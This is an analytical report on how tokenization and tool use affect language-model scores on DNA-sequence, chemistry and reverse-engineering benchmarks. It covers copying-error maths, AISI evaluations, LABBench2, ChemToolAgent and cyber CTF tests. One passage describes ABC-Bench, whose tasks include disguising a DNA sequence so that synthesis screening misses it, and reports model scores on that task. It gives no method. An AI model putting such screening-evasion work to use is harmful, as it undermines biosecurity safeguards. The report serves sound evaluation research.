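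In another experiment, they repeated a block of four to ten symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. The three models they tested copied more accurately when the changes broke up more of the repetition. Their explanation is that a model copies partly by matching the last few tokens it wrote to the same tokens in the prompt and writing whatever follows them there. If those tokens occur in several places, the model can continue from the wrong one.

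For the two-symbol strings, Wen and colleagues chose symbols that each model's tokenizer treats as a single token. The models still made mistakes, so differences in how the tokenizer splits the string can't be the main cause. Models can therefore miscopy a string for reasons that are outside the definition of tokenization bias. The tokenizer may still affect how repetitive the model's input is. Guo and colleagues note that one OpenAI tokenizer turns 300 copies of the letter b into 75 identical tokens, and another tokenizer could produce a different number.

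DNA is probably harder to copy than the random letters and easier than the two-symbol strings. In a random 3,000-letter string that uses the whole alphabet, a run of six letters almost never occurs twice. In a random string of the same length with only four letters, about half of the six-letter runs occur again. A model can tell these repeated runs apart by looking further back, but real DNA also contains long repeats, such as the same few bases dozens of times in a row. A model may therefore copy an ordinary gene fairly reliably and a repetitive region much less reliably. None of these experiments used DNA, so this is a guess.

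The tests also limited how much the models could reason. Wen and colleagues set Gemini to low thinking and turned thinking off for DeepSeek and Qwen, while Guo and colleagues used no reasoning setting above medium. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also have successors, which may copy strings better.

Some copying errors are very small. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which copied between 43% and 67% of random strings resembling encryption keys exactly. One model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" in the middle of a key but copied the characters around it correctly. An error like this in a SMILES string could change the molecule, because a capital C and a lowercase c stand for different kinds of carbon atom.

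They also report that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model, scored only 56% at copying clauses from contracts. That task required the model to find the right clauses and put them in a set format, so many of the failures may not have been copying errors. Extra training on the task raised the score of one of the small models from 19% to 99%, which suggests it had mostly misunderstood what to return.

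### How small errors add up

The chance of a perfect copy falls with length, as it does when a model spells a sequence out, but here length is counted in tokens. If errors are independent and each token has a chance ε of being wrong, the chance of copying T tokens perfectly is (1−ε)^T, as Haque and colleagues explain. The table uses an ε of 0.0001, or one error in 10,000 tokens, and compares a tokenizer that uses one token per base with one that uses one token per three bases.

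| Length of sequence | Perfect copies at one base per token | Perfect copies at three bases per token |
|---|---|---|
| 300 bases | 97% | 99% |
| 3,000 bases | 74% | 90% |
| 30,000 bases | 5% | 37% |

For the 3,000-base sequence, T is 3,000 if each token holds one base and 1,000 if each holds three. If any copying error makes the final answer wrong, the model with three bases per token scores 16 percentage points higher, even though the two have the same biology knowledge and run the same Python function. Using the tool stops the tokenizer from affecting the calculation, but the tokenizer still affects the score through copying errors.

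The gap depends on the assumption that both models have the same ε, which may well be false. There are 64 possible three-base tokens and only four single bases, so a model that writes three bases at a time has more ways to get each token wrong. If its ε were three times as high, at 0.0003, it would produce a perfect copy 74% of the time, the same as the single-base model. The tokenizer affects the result only if it changes the error rate per base, and these studies did not measure that for DNA. The formula is also only a rough guide, because general-purpose tokenizers cut DNA into pieces of uneven length and errors tend to cluster in repeats.

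An ε of 0.0001 may be too high for leading models on sequences with few repeats. If a model copied 50 random strings of 3,000 letters without a mistake, its true failure rate would probably be below 6% per string, or about 0.00002 errors per letter. At 0.00001 errors per token, the success rates for 3,000 bases would be 97% and 99%, and most tests would be too small to detect that difference.

### Missed calls, broken code and misread results

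A model that has tools may still answer without them, for example by trying to count the bases itself. The tokenizer then matters as much as it does in the tool-free condition. Suppose two models get 60% and 30% of some sequence items right without tools, and both get 95% right when they run code. If each runs code on 80% of the items, chosen at random, they will score 88% and 82%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 6, all from the items on which the models didn't run code. Evaluators can identify these items from the harness's logs.

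Other failures come from the code. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) examined small, older models that answered mathematics questions by writing programs. Most of their mistakes were wrong numbers. Among the rest, the most common were undefined names, invalid syntax and programs that returned nothing. A current model makes fewer of these mistakes and can usually fix them if the harness shows the error message and allows another attempt.

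Malformed input is harder to catch when the code still runs. In SMILES, a backslash can describe the geometry around a double bond, and a lowercase n stands for a nitrogen atom in an aromatic ring. If a model writes a backslash followed by n in an ordinary Python string, Python interprets `\n` as a line break. The chemistry software then receives the wrong molecule even though the model copied every character correctly.

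The model can also misread a correct result. Python counts positions from zero and biologists usually count from one, so a site that Python finds at 146 is at base 147. If the answer is a long sequence, such as the complementary strand, the model must copy it from the output into its reply, which adds another copying step. Long tool responses also lower performance more generally, by between 7% and 91% in an earlier benchmark that Labate and colleagues cite.

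Some wrong answers will therefore remain even when the copying and the code are perfect. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a harness that solves sequence questions by running code, and the four models tested with it still scored only 66% to 75% on one question set. Some of the missed points may be due to flaws in the test, because a manual audit found that several of its design questions had more than one valid answer.

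### Checking the copy

The simplest safeguard is a length check. The prompt states that the sequence has 3,000 bases, and the code stops if the copied string has any other length. This catches dropped bases and most cases where the model stops early or runs past the end of a repeat. It misses substitutions because they don't change the length.

A checksum, a short code calculated from the whole string, catches substitutions as well, because changing even one base almost always changes it. The evaluator calculates the checksum beforehand and puts it in the prompt, and the model's program recalculates it from the copied string. Haque and colleagues recommend both checks for generated code, although their first suggestion is to load the data from a file.

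A failed check helps most if the model can try again. At the error rate in the table, the two models copy 3,000 bases perfectly 74% and 90% of the time on the first attempt. With up to three attempts, these figures rise to 98% and 99.9%, and the gap falls from 16 points to less than 2. This again assumes that errors are independent. A model that loses its place in a repeat may do so on every attempt, in which case the check will detect the error but retrying won't fix it.

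Developers can also make copying more reliable as the model writes. Zhang and colleagues built an add-on that compares the output with the source text and adjusts the model's choice of the next token. With the add-on, the three small models copied an average of 88% of random strings exactly, up from 55%. The add-on needs access to the model's internal calculations, so an outside evaluator could not use it on a closed model.

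After the test, however, an evaluator can compare the sequence in the model's code with the one in the prompt. This takes a few lines of code and nothing more from the model, and it gives the model's copying error rate on the sequences the test uses. Evaluators could then separate the wrong answers that followed a bad copy from those that followed a perfect one. Tokenization doesn't cause every bad copy, since models also lose their place in repetitive strings, but the count would show how much of a gap between two models could come from copying.

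## What happened when biology tests were run with and without sequence software?

Models usually score higher on DNA and protein questions when they can run code. On one large question set, tools also brought the scores of models from different companies much closer together. Removing tokenization bias could produce this result, but so could the other help the models received, since the tools also did their arithmetic and, in the clearest case, came with planning, memory and written instructions.

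### Two government reports from 2024

An early comparison came from the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a government body that tested models before release. In late 2024, it and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The biology results in their joint report come only from US AISI.

US AISI tested four models with and without tools on questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions. It used 600 questions from the SeqQA section, which covers reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, and 33 from CloningScenarios, which covers joining pieces of DNA into a new molecule. The tools were a Python interpreter with Biopython, pydna (which simulates cloning) and primer3-py (which designs primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts). The human experts who provided the comparison scores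 could also use software on these questions.

Tools significantly improved the sequence scores of the new Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, but had no clear effect on cloning scores. With tools, the new Sonnet did slightly better than the human experts on sequences. The report shows the scores as bars without printed values, so readers can only estimate each gain by eye.

The cloning test has only 33 questions, so its result is weak evidence. If a model gets about half of them right, its score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Treating the two runs as independent, a gain would need to be about 25 points to be distinguishable from chance, compared with about 6 points for the 600 sequence questions. Tools could therefore have raised the cloning scores by 10 or 15 points without a detectable difference.

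In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a second report, on OpenAI's o1. US AISI repeated the comparison with a slightly larger set of software. Tools improved the sequence scores of o1 and all four older models, but again had only marginal effects on cloning. The first report had not listed two of those older models, GPT-4o and the previous version of Sonnet, among the models that clearly benefited. Both reports tested the same versions of these two models, so their tokenizers had not changed. US AISI may have improved the harness between reports, or the second report may have used a looser standard for the older models, since it calls o1's gain significant but describes theirs only as improvements.

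US AISI staff read the logs of trial runs for common mistakes, such as code that failed because the model had not escaped its input properly, and adjusted the harness to prevent them. In the first report, the two institutes had tuned their harnesses mainly for the Sonnet models, and they warned that this could create arbitrary differences between models. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff changed its prompts and added ways to recover from errors.

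Even with tools, o1 seemed to do worse than the human experts on sequences, whereas the new Sonnet had done slightly better than them a month earlier. Yet o1 solved more of US AISI's hacking challenges than any of the older models. Its weaker result on sequences may therefore reflect how well it worked with the tools more than its underlying ability.

### Answers that were off by one

US AISI also rewrote 200 of the SeqQA questions so that o1 and the other models had to write an answer instead of choosing from a list. The models still had tools, but most scored lower on the rewritten questions. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one. For example, o1 gave the length of a copied stretch of DNA as 380 bases instead of 379. When asked for the lengths of the fragments left after an enzyme cuts a sequence, it answered 50, 876 and 74 instead of 49, 876 and 75.

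The fragment lengths add up to 1,000 in both cases. If o1 had dropped a base while copying the sequence into its code, its fragments would have added up to 999. It seems to have had a sequence of the right length and placed both cuts one base too far along. It probably mistook where the enzyme cuts or how to number the bases, neither of which involves the tokenizer. The 380-base answer is harder to diagnose, because either a copying error or a counting mistake could produce it.

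The multiple-choice format can hide errors like these. A model that calculates 380 will probably choose the correct answer, 379, if the other options are far away. The format can also hide small errors that the tokenizer causes, so multiple-choice scores may understate the tokenizer's effect both with and without tools.

US AISI also had o1 answer each cloning question 20 times with tools and scored its most common answer. This brought o1 to about the level of the human experts. Taking the most common answer only helps if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one, so many of o1's mistakes must have varied from one attempt to the next. Both copying errors and planning mistakes can vary in this way.

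### Two models with the same tokenizer

Comparing GPT-4o with o1-preview gives a rough check on the tokenizer's role. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* lists GPT-4o and OpenAI's o-series under one tokenizer, so both models should have received the same tokens for each DNA sequence. In the first report, tools clearly helped o1-preview, while GPT-4o was not listed among the models that gained significantly. If their gains really differed, the tokenizer can't be the reason. A better explanation would be that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was better at deciding what to compute and writing the code.

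Finding a significant gain for only one of the two models does not establish that their gains differed, and in the second report, tools helped both. The same tokens can also hinder one model more than another, because one may have learned more about which letters each token contains.

The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would make a second pair if they share a tokenizer. They probably do, since they came out four months apart under the same name, but this is not certain. Anthropic changed the tokenizer between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so even a small update can include a new one.

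### LABBench2 and the "great equalizer"

*LABBench2* is harder than its predecessor, LAB-Bench, with accuracy on matching parts of the two tests falling by 26% to 46%, depending on the model. Its sequence section, SeqQA2, has 400 questions, with 20 versions of each of 20 question types. Models have to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Where several answers could be right, as in primer design, a program checks the answer by simulating the reaction. The cloning section has only 14 tasks, and each requires a complete plan that a program can also simulate.

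Laurent and colleagues ran the test on several leading models with and without tools. Tools substantially raised scores on the sequence and cloning tasks, and the researchers call them a "great equalizer" across models there. They present the scores in charts and do not quantify how much the gaps between models narrowed.

The tool condition combined code execution with web search. Laurent and colleagues think code produced the gains on sequence tasks, which is plausible, but they did not test the two tools separately. Search could help a model find an enzyme's recognition site or the rules for designing a primer, and that help would be unrelated to how a tokenizer splits DNA.

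*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a system that retrieves biological evidence for a model. On the original SeqQA questions, with the option to decline, this evidence raised GPT-5.4's overall accuracy from 52.5% to 63.8%. Most of the gain came from answering more questions, as the share it attempted rose from 85.0% to 98.8%. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose only from 61.8% to 64.6%. Had that stayed at 61.8%, answering more questions would still have raised overall accuracy to 61.1%, which accounts for nearly 9 of the 11 points gained. US AISI avoided this effect in its comparison by making the models answer every question.

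The results also varied across the 20 question types in SeqQA2. All the models did worst when they had to find or change a specific part of a sequence, as in designing primers or identifying an amino acid. They did better on operations that cover a whole sequence, such as measuring its complexity or scoring how well two sequences align. Tools helped especially with some calculation questions, including those on GC content and enzyme kinetics.

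Questions about enzyme kinetics, the study of how fast enzymes drive reactions, depend mainly on formulas and numbers, so the way a tokenizer splits DNA is unlikely to explain why tools helped. For GC content, a tool could help with either the counting or the division. The low scores on primer design are also ambiguous, because a primer has to match an exact position, which tokenization could make harder, and meet several other requirements at once, which is difficult for any model.

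### Pasted sequences and files

*LABBench2* provides some indirect evidence about copying errors because it can supply many of its sequences in the prompt, supply them as files, or leave the model to find them in a database. If copying errors were a major problem, models with tools should do better with files, because they wouldn't have to transcribe the sequences.

On SeqQA2, models scored slightly higher with the sequence in the prompt, but those that could accept files scored nearly as well with them. Copying errors therefore probably had little effect on the total score. Alternatively, files may have prevented some copying errors but introduced about as many other mistakes.

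On the cloning tasks, however, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with tools seemed to do better when the sequences were provided as files. Laurent and colleagues suggest that this happened because the sequences were long, often 3,000 bases or more. Copying errors would produce this pattern, but each of the 14 tasks is worth about 7 percentage points, so one or two tasks could account for the difference.

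OpenAI's API did not accept the right file types for GPT 5.2 Pro, which artificially lowered the model's score on file-based questions. Someone who compared companies on those questions alone could mistake the lower score for a lack of skill with sequences.

When models had to find the sequences themselves, all of them did very poorly, even with tools. Tools can equalize scores on sequence questions only if the model already has the right sequence.

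Refusals can distort the cloning scores too. In a rerun of Laurent and colleagues' benchmark, published on a UK government software site, the model declined about 40% of the 14 cloning tasks (five or six) on biosecurity grounds. That many refusals could hide a large gain from using tools.

### Four models in one harness

The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* gives the most precise figures on convergence. It tested four companies' models on SeqQA2 with and without its harness. The team later regraded the answers under revised rules, and the table gives both sets of scores.

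| Model | Without harness | With harness | Without harness, regraded | With harness, regraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.75% | 75.00% | 63.50% | 71.25% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.75% | 69.25% | 35.00% | 67.50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.50% | 66.00% | 25.50% | 62.50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.61% | 68.50% | 25.25% | 65.25% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 33 points | 9 points | 38 points | 9 points |

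The harness raised the three weaker models to about the level GPT-5.5 reached without it. GPT-5.5 improved much less, so the gap between the best and worst models shrank by roughly three-quarters under both sets of rules.

The exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. The team regraded the test because many design questions have more than one valid answer, and a manual review accepted 63 of 91 cases. Yet seven of the eight scores in the table fell after regrading, and Kimi's score without the harness fell by 10 points. So a change in the grading rules could move a model's score by more than the remaining gap between the best and worst models with the harness. DeepSeek's original 31.61% doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 400, so that run probably covered fewer questions. The averages in the report's abstract match neither set of scores.

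Besides running Python, the harness plans each analysis, revises the plan as results come in, stores intermediate results, searches scientific databases and gives the model written procedures for common tasks. On *BixBench*, a separate test of longer biological analyses, GPT-5.4 scored 79% with the full harness, 57% without the memory component and 42% without any of the written procedures. These components probably matter less for the shorter questions in SeqQA2, but the results there don't show how much of the gain came from code.

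The condition without the harness may not have been tool-free either. The report describes it as using the model's programming interface with "attachment injection / file tools", so the models may have had some help reading files.

Better formatting may also account for some of the gain. The team found that a wrong unit, the wrong number of decimal places or a badly formatted sequence could cause an otherwise sound answer to be marked wrong. They suggest that GPT-5.5 gained less partly because it already followed instructions and formatted its answers well. If the other three models often lost points this way, a harness that fixed their formatting would narrow the gap between the models' scores even if it did nothing about tokenization.

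### What ABC-Bench adds

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks more directly relevant to biosecurity. The models had to design DNA fragments that would join into a longer sequence, disguise a sequence so that DNA suppliers' safety checks would miss it, and program a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. Each task came with Python, Biopython and other software. The main results don't include a condition without tools, so they can't show how much the tools helped or whether the tools narrowed the gaps between models.

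Liu and colleagues' results show that models can still differ widely when all of them have tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 1.00 on the robot task and from 0.70 to 1.00 on fragment design. Three Claude models refused more than half of their attempts at fragment design. Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, so a model can get a perfect score even if it refused most of its attempts. On the task of disguising a sequence, three models refused every attempt and a fourth refused more than 90%. The other four scored between 0.39 and 0.78.

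Human experts averaged 0.33 on fragment design, 0.22 on disguising a sequence and 0.20 on the robot task. These scores may understate the experts' ability. The test asked them to write code, but Liu and colleagues note that an expert would normally design fragments with a dedicated program or by hand. They also say the benchmark's most important limitation is that an agent can largely complete the tasks by writing code. A high score therefore depends heavily on programming skill as well as biology.

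The researchers also tried the robot task in a real laboratory with an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. Its code often failed at first because it got the exact name of a piece of equipment wrong. A person showed the model each error message, and it consistently fixed the problem in one attempt. DNA assembly then succeeded in all three experiments. The model had done worse in the simulated test, and Liu and colleagues suspect this was because it didn't always check its work with the simulator. The model and its tokenizer were the same in both settings, so the way an evaluator handles errors may greatly affect a score obtained with tools.

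### Why the SeqQA2 scores converged

None of the four models scored above 75% on SeqQA2 with the *Bioinfoysis* harness, so they still had room to improve, but they may have reached a practical ceiling. GPT-5.5 missed 141 of the 400 questions without the harness and 100 with it, a 29% reduction, while DeepSeek's failure rate fell by 54%. One explanation is that GPT-5.5 could already answer most of the questions that the harness makes easy, and that all four models still missed many of the same difficult ones when they used it.

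Sequence software helped most with tasks such as cutting a sequence with enzymes, measuring GC content and designing primers. Even with it, the models still had difficulty identifying amino acids, reasoning about mutations that leave a protein unchanged and designing primers for one assembly method. If the four models failed many of the same questions, their scores would be close together whether or not the tokenizer still affected them. Results for individual questions would show how much the failures overlap.

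On *LABBench2*'s 86 questions about biological databases, the harness widened the gap between the best and worst models from 8 points to 16. Scores ranged from 0% to 8% without it and from 21% to 37% with it. The harness therefore does not always bring models' scores closer together. This is only weak evidence that it solved a problem specific to sequences, because the scores without it were so close to zero that there was little room for a gap.

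Removing tokenization bias probably accounts for only a small part of the convergence on SeqQA2. To explain the whole original gap, the tokenizers of GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek would each have to lower scores by about 30 points compared with OpenAI's. In the controlled experiments with small models, changing the tokenizer usually moved average scores by only a few points. Differences in reasoning, calculation and answer formatting are more likely to produce a 30-point gap. However, those experiments did not include DNA questions, and changing the tokenizer had much larger effects on a few individual tests. The tokenizer could therefore matter much more for questions such as predicting where an enzyme cuts.

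## What do chemistry software and disassemblers change?

Chemistry software can fully answer some questions about a molecule, so the model only has to report a short answer. A disassembler produces instructions that the model still has to read as tokens and interpret. Tools therefore remove much more of the tokenizer's effect from a question about a chemical formula than from a typical reverse-engineering test, where the model has to work out what a program does without its source code.

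### Aspirin in RDKit

The SMILES string for aspirin is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. Each letter stands for an atom, and lowercase letters mark atoms in an aromatic ring. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and the two atoms labeled 1 are bonded to each other, which closes the ring. The string leaves out all eight hydrogens because a chemist can work them out from the number of bonds each atom normally forms.

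RDKit reads the string symbol by symbol and builds a list of 13 atoms and the 13 bonds between them. It then fills in the missing hydrogens and counts.

| Part of the string | Carbon | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC(=O)O, the group attached to the ring through an oxygen | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| c1ccccc1, the ring | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| C(=O)O, the acid group | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 4 |

The answer is C9H8O4. One tokenizer might keep "ccccc" in one piece and another might split it into five, but RDKit receives the same 21 characters either way. With RDKit, changing the tokenizer, as *The Tokenization Bottleneck* does, could affect the formula only through copying errors. The same applies to other exact operations. *ChemOrch* (2025) lists several that RDKit performs, including searching a molecule for a smaller structure and calculating numerical properties.

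Aspirin would make a poor test item because its formula appears widely on the web, so a model could answer from memory without reading the string. To measure the tokenizer's effect, an evaluator needs unfamiliar molecules.

Copying errors are also easier to catch in SMILES than in DNA. Any string of A, C, G and T is a possible DNA sequence, but SMILES has a grammar. If the model drops one of the ring carbons in aspirin, RDKit rejects the string, because five aromatic carbons can't pair off into double bonds. The model gets an error message and can try again. If it drops the first C instead, the string describes a different, valid molecule, and RDKit returns the formula C8H6O4 without a warning.

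A molecule can also have several correct SMILES strings. OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O is aspirin too, written from the other end. A grader that compares text would mark it wrong if the reference answer used the other string, so graders usually convert both strings to a standard form first. A tokenizer may split the two versions differently, which lets evaluators change the tokens without changing the molecule.

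RDKit can't determine which of two reactions would work better, whether two chemicals are safe to store together, or why a procedure failed. The tokenizer probably has little effect on how well a model answers these questions, even without RDKit. They may also matter more in a dangerous-capability test than questions about formulas, which anyone with a laptop can answer using RDKit.

### ChemToolAgent

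The most detailed comparison of chemistry answers with and without tools is *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4o and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and in a harness with 29 tools. The tools included Python, web search, a chemical database, an RDKit function that turns a SMILES string into a formula, and neural networks that predict the products of reactions or the properties of molecules.

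The researchers used specialized and general questions. The specialized ones covered 14 tasks involving molecules and reactions, with 50 questions per task. The general ones were exam-style questions from three existing tests: 70 high school and college questions from MMLU, 223 college calculation questions from SciBench and 93 graduate questions from GPQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the specialized tasks and all three general tests.

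| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula from SMILES | 8 | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| Formula from systematic name | 12 | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| Product of a reaction | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Starting materials of a reaction | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| MMLU chemistry | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| SciBench chemistry | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

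The formula questions are the aspirin problem with less familiar molecules. Both models almost always failed without tools, but with tools they answered all 100 questions correctly. This required them to copy each SMILES string into the tool call accurately enough to get the right formula, so their true failure rate was probably below 3%. Some copying errors could still have gone undetected, because SMILES uses the @ symbol to record whether a molecule is left- or right-handed, and dropping it would leave the formula unchanged.

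Without tools, GPT-4o got four of the 50 formulas right and Claude got two. That difference is too small for these results to show that tools removed a tokenization gap between the two models. The tokenizer may have contributed to both models' failures, but so did a lack of training on such tasks. LlaSMol, a version of the small Mistral model trained on tasks from the same collection, got 96% of the formulas right without tools.

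Yu and colleagues also ran the same formula questions with ChemCrow, an earlier chemistry harness with 18 tools. GPT-4o scored 88% with it and Claude scored 42%. The gap between the two models was therefore 46 points with ChemCrow, compared with 4 points with no tools and zero with another toolkit. ChemCrow had fewer tools for converting between chemical notations, and the researchers suspect that some of its tools were unreliable. An evaluator who tested only with ChemCrow might have concluded that GPT-4o was much better at reading molecules.

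### When the tool knows the chemistry

The gains on reactions have a different explanation, which is that both models called a neural network IBM had trained to predict reaction products. They scored 78% and 80% on that task, about the same as the best specialist software (78%). On the reverse task, both models and the specialist software scored 42%. The language models did little more than pass on the question, so the scores mostly measure the predictor.

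RDKit applies fixed rules to a SMILES string, while a reaction predictor makes the chemical judgment that the question is supposed to test. A large gain from a predictor therefore isn't evidence that the tokenizer has a large effect, even if the question contains SMILES strings. If an evaluator reports a single score for a toolkit that contains both, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from reading the string correctly.

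A later study, *ChemHTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), shows the same problem more clearly. GPT-4o was asked for the SMILES string of a molecule matching each of 100 written descriptions. Alone, it got one exactly right. It got 25 right with a tool that looks up names and 35 with ChemDFM, a language model trained on chemistry, but ChemDFM got 32 right by itself. The best combination of the two tools, which the researchers had tuned on separate examples, reached 38.

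ChemDFM is also a language model with its own tokenizer. When GPT-4o passes it a string, the calculation depends on ChemDFM's tokenizer instead of GPT-4o's. Two models that rely on the same specialist model could score about the same because they share its weaknesses.

### Why tools didn't help with exam questions

On the general questions, tools lowered the score in five of six comparisons. Each drop alone is weak evidence, because a score of about 75% on 70 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, and the MMLU drops were 7 and 9.5 points. The consistent direction is more convincing. Only Claude on SciBench improved, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its frequent use of Python for calculations.

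The gap between the two models on GPQA was about 12 points both with and without tools, as we would expect if it came from knowledge and reasoning. This also suggests that a tool that equalizes formula scores may not narrow the gap on the rest of a chemistry test.

A chemist and two doctoral students sorted the GPT-4o agent's wrong answers by cause. On the specialized tasks, more than 99% of 102 errors came from the tools, mostly from wrong predictions by the neural networks. On the MMLU questions, more than 90% of 64 errors were mistakes in reasoning.

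In one of these, the model had to determine what would be left after a gram of rubidium reacted with a gram of bromine. Python correctly calculated 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine. Each bromine molecule reacts with two rubidium atoms, so using up the bromine would take about 0.0125 moles of rubidium, more than was available. Some bromine should therefore have been left over, but the model concluded that the leftover was rubidium.

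Only a small share of the errors came from how the model called a tool. In one example, the model put "SMILES:" in front of the molecule's string, and the tool rejected the input. The model made the same mistake with a second tool, then called a tool that put the question to GPT-4o again with only a rough description of the molecule. The final answer was wrong. A better harness could have removed the prefix.

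The researchers suggest two reasons why tools made reasoning worse. The model had to choose tools and interpret their output as well as solve the problem, and the output was sometimes wrong. For one question asking which of four elements had the lowest electron affinity, a web search returned silicon instead of calcium, and the model used that answer. Putting five worked examples in the prompt helped. With them, Claude scored 82.9% on MMLU with tools and 78.6% without, although GPT-4o still did slightly better without tools.

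Both models are more than two years old, and developers have since trained their models heavily on tool use, so the drop on general questions may well have disappeared. The perfect formula scores are more likely to persist, because the calculation was already exact and newer models are unlikely to be worse at calling the tool that does it.

### Newer chemistry models

A direct comparison of current leading models with and without RDKit is hard to find. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tests GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on chemistry tasks, but always with tools. Its main result is that its own system, built on a model with only 8 billion parameters, outperformed both overall, with a score of 91.8%. It also reports that GPT-5.5 often made too few tool calls to solve the task. Even a recent model may therefore leave part of a toolkit unused, and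 its score on some questions would then reflect its own reading of the string.

Whether a model uses RDKit may also depend on whether anyone tells it to. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) tested a model on GPQA chemistry questions after training it to use code for mathematics. The researchers never mentioned RDKit in the training data or prompts, and checked whether the model would find and use the library by itself. They compared it with DeepSeek-R1-32B, but the two models differ in training as well as in how they use tools, so a difference in their scores can't isolate the effect of RDKit. If an evaluator's harness includes RDKit without listing it in the prompt, the test partly measures whether the model looks for it unprompted.

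### Three bytes of machine code

In machine code for ordinary desktop processors, the bytes 48 89 e5 are an instruction to copy the value in rsp to rbp. These are two registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. Many functions begin with this instruction to mark where their own data starts.

To read the instruction from the bytes, a model has to know that 48 selects 64-bit registers and 89 means "copy". It then has to unpack e5 into the binary digits 11 100 101, where 100 stands for rsp and 101 for rbp. A disassembler does all this exactly, but different disassemblers print the result differently.

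| Format | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Hexadecimal bytes | 48 89 e5 |
| Intel style | mov rbp, rsp |
| Default style of objdump, a common Linux disassembler | mov %rsp,%rbp |
| Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering program | MOV RBP,RSP |

All four lines describe the same instruction, but a tokenizer will probably split each of them differently. One tokenizer might keep "rbp" whole, while another splits it into "r" and "bp". The model still has to tell rbp from rsp, which differ by one letter, and the objdump version lists the two registers in reverse order. So a disassembler replaces one tokenized notation with another. This probably makes the tokenizer matter less, because the names are more regular than raw bytes and models have seen more assembly code than hexadecimal dumps, but none of the studies covered here measures how much less.

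RDKit's output can be the final answer, but a disassembler usually produces thousands of lines that the model has to interpret. The model may then need to copy an address or a constant from them into a script, which brings back the transcription step.

If a test gives the bytes as text, the model also has to copy them into the disassembler. If it drops the 48 from 48 89 e5 ("mov rbp, rsp"), the remaining bytes still form a valid instruction, "mov ebp, esp", which copies 32 bits instead of 64. The disassembler can't detect that a byte is missing. Most reverse-engineering tests avoid this problem by supplying the program as a file.

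### Disassembly and decompilation

A disassembler translates machine code roughly one instruction at a time. A decompiler tries to reconstruct something closer to the original source code, with variables, conditions and loops. The table shows typical output from each for a simple function that adds one to a number, although the details depend on the software.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Original source code in C | `int next(int n) { return n + 1; }` |
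| Machine code | `8d 47 01 c3` |
| Disassembly | `lea eax, [rdi+1]` followed by `ret` |
| Decompiled code | `int FUN_00101120(int param_1) { return param_1 + 1; }` |

The decompiled version is easier to read, but it lacks the names "next" and "n". Developers often strip names from a finished program, and the compiler discards most information about what kind of data each variable holds. The decompiler has to infer the missing types and structure, and it sometimes gets them wrong on longer functions. Disassembly can also go wrong, for instance if it starts in the middle of an instruction, but it involves much less guesswork.

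*Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) reports that most reverse-engineering agents work from decompiled code, usually produced by Ghidra or the commercial program IDA Pro. In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026), the researchers instead steered their agent towards disassembly so that decompilation errors would not affect its later decisions.

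Decompiled code probably reduces the tokenizer's effect more than disassembly does, because it looks like C and every major model was trained on a lot of C. But a decompilation error can make a model fail for a reason unrelated to its tokenizer or its skill. If two models receive the same faulty code, both may give the same wrong answer, which makes them look more alike than they are.

Studies are also hard to compare because they give models different inputs. The survey *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) records each study's inputs, which include assembly, Ghidra's decompiled code and decompiled Java. A model's score on one of these is weak evidence of how it would do on another.

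### The 2024 cyber tests

Cyber evaluators often use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the model must find a secret string hidden in a program or on a computer system. Most of these tests supply tools from the start, so evaluators often have no tool-free score for comparison.

In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested models on cyber challenges with Python, a command line and the disassembler Ghidra, all running on Kali Linux, a system that comes with many security programs. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional competitions, and UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. On Cybench, the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% of the challenges in at least one of ten attempts, and o1 later solved 45%. The institutes published scores with and without tools for biology, but only scores with tools for cyber.

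The closest the testers came to comparing tools was accidental. After running its full set of challenges on the new Sonnet, UK AISI found that its Python tool was timing out and that the agent was mishandling the target computer's name. Fixing both problems raised performance, though the report does not give the size of the gain.

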